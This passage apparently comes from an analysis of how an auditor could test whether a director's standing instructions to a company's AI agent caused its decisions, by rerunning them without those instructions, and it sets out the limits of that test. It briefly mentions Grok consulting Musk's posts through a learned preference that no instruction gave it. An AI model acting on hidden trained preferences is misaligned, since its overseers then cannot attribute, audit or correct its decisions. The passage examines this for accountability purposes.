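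Ms Rao's 40 live messages stay in the material in every run, so the 78 does not measure their effect. To measure it, the auditor would need another rerun without the messages. The auditor could not simply add the two results, since the AI may have followed a message only because the standing instructions told it to.

Gaps in the logs could ruin the test. If nobody kept the hauliers' quotes, the auditor cannot recreate the choice between them. Without the instructions, the AI might also request information that nobody obtained at the time, such as a valuation, and the auditor would have to guess the answer. The test also examines each decision separately. Without Ms Rao's instructions, Harrow might never have opened the Leeds depot in March, and the June decision about hiring drivers for it would not have arisen.

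The auditor must also use the same model. If the developer has withdrawn it and the auditor uses its successor, 70 decisions might change even with the instructions in place. Most of those changes would probably come from the new model, and it would be very hard to tell what the instructions contributed to the old one. A developer that deletes old versions after a few months could make the test impossible before a liquidator is appointed.

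The test would also miss a preference learned in training, because that preference would affect the decisions with or without the instructions. Removing Grok's instructions might not have stopped it from looking up Musk's posts, since none of those instructions had told it to.

The result would be the same if Mr Cole had written the instructions, or if Ms Rao had typed them at a customer's request. To identify their author, the auditor would need the developer's version history, and evidence of who used the account that changed the text and who told them what to write.
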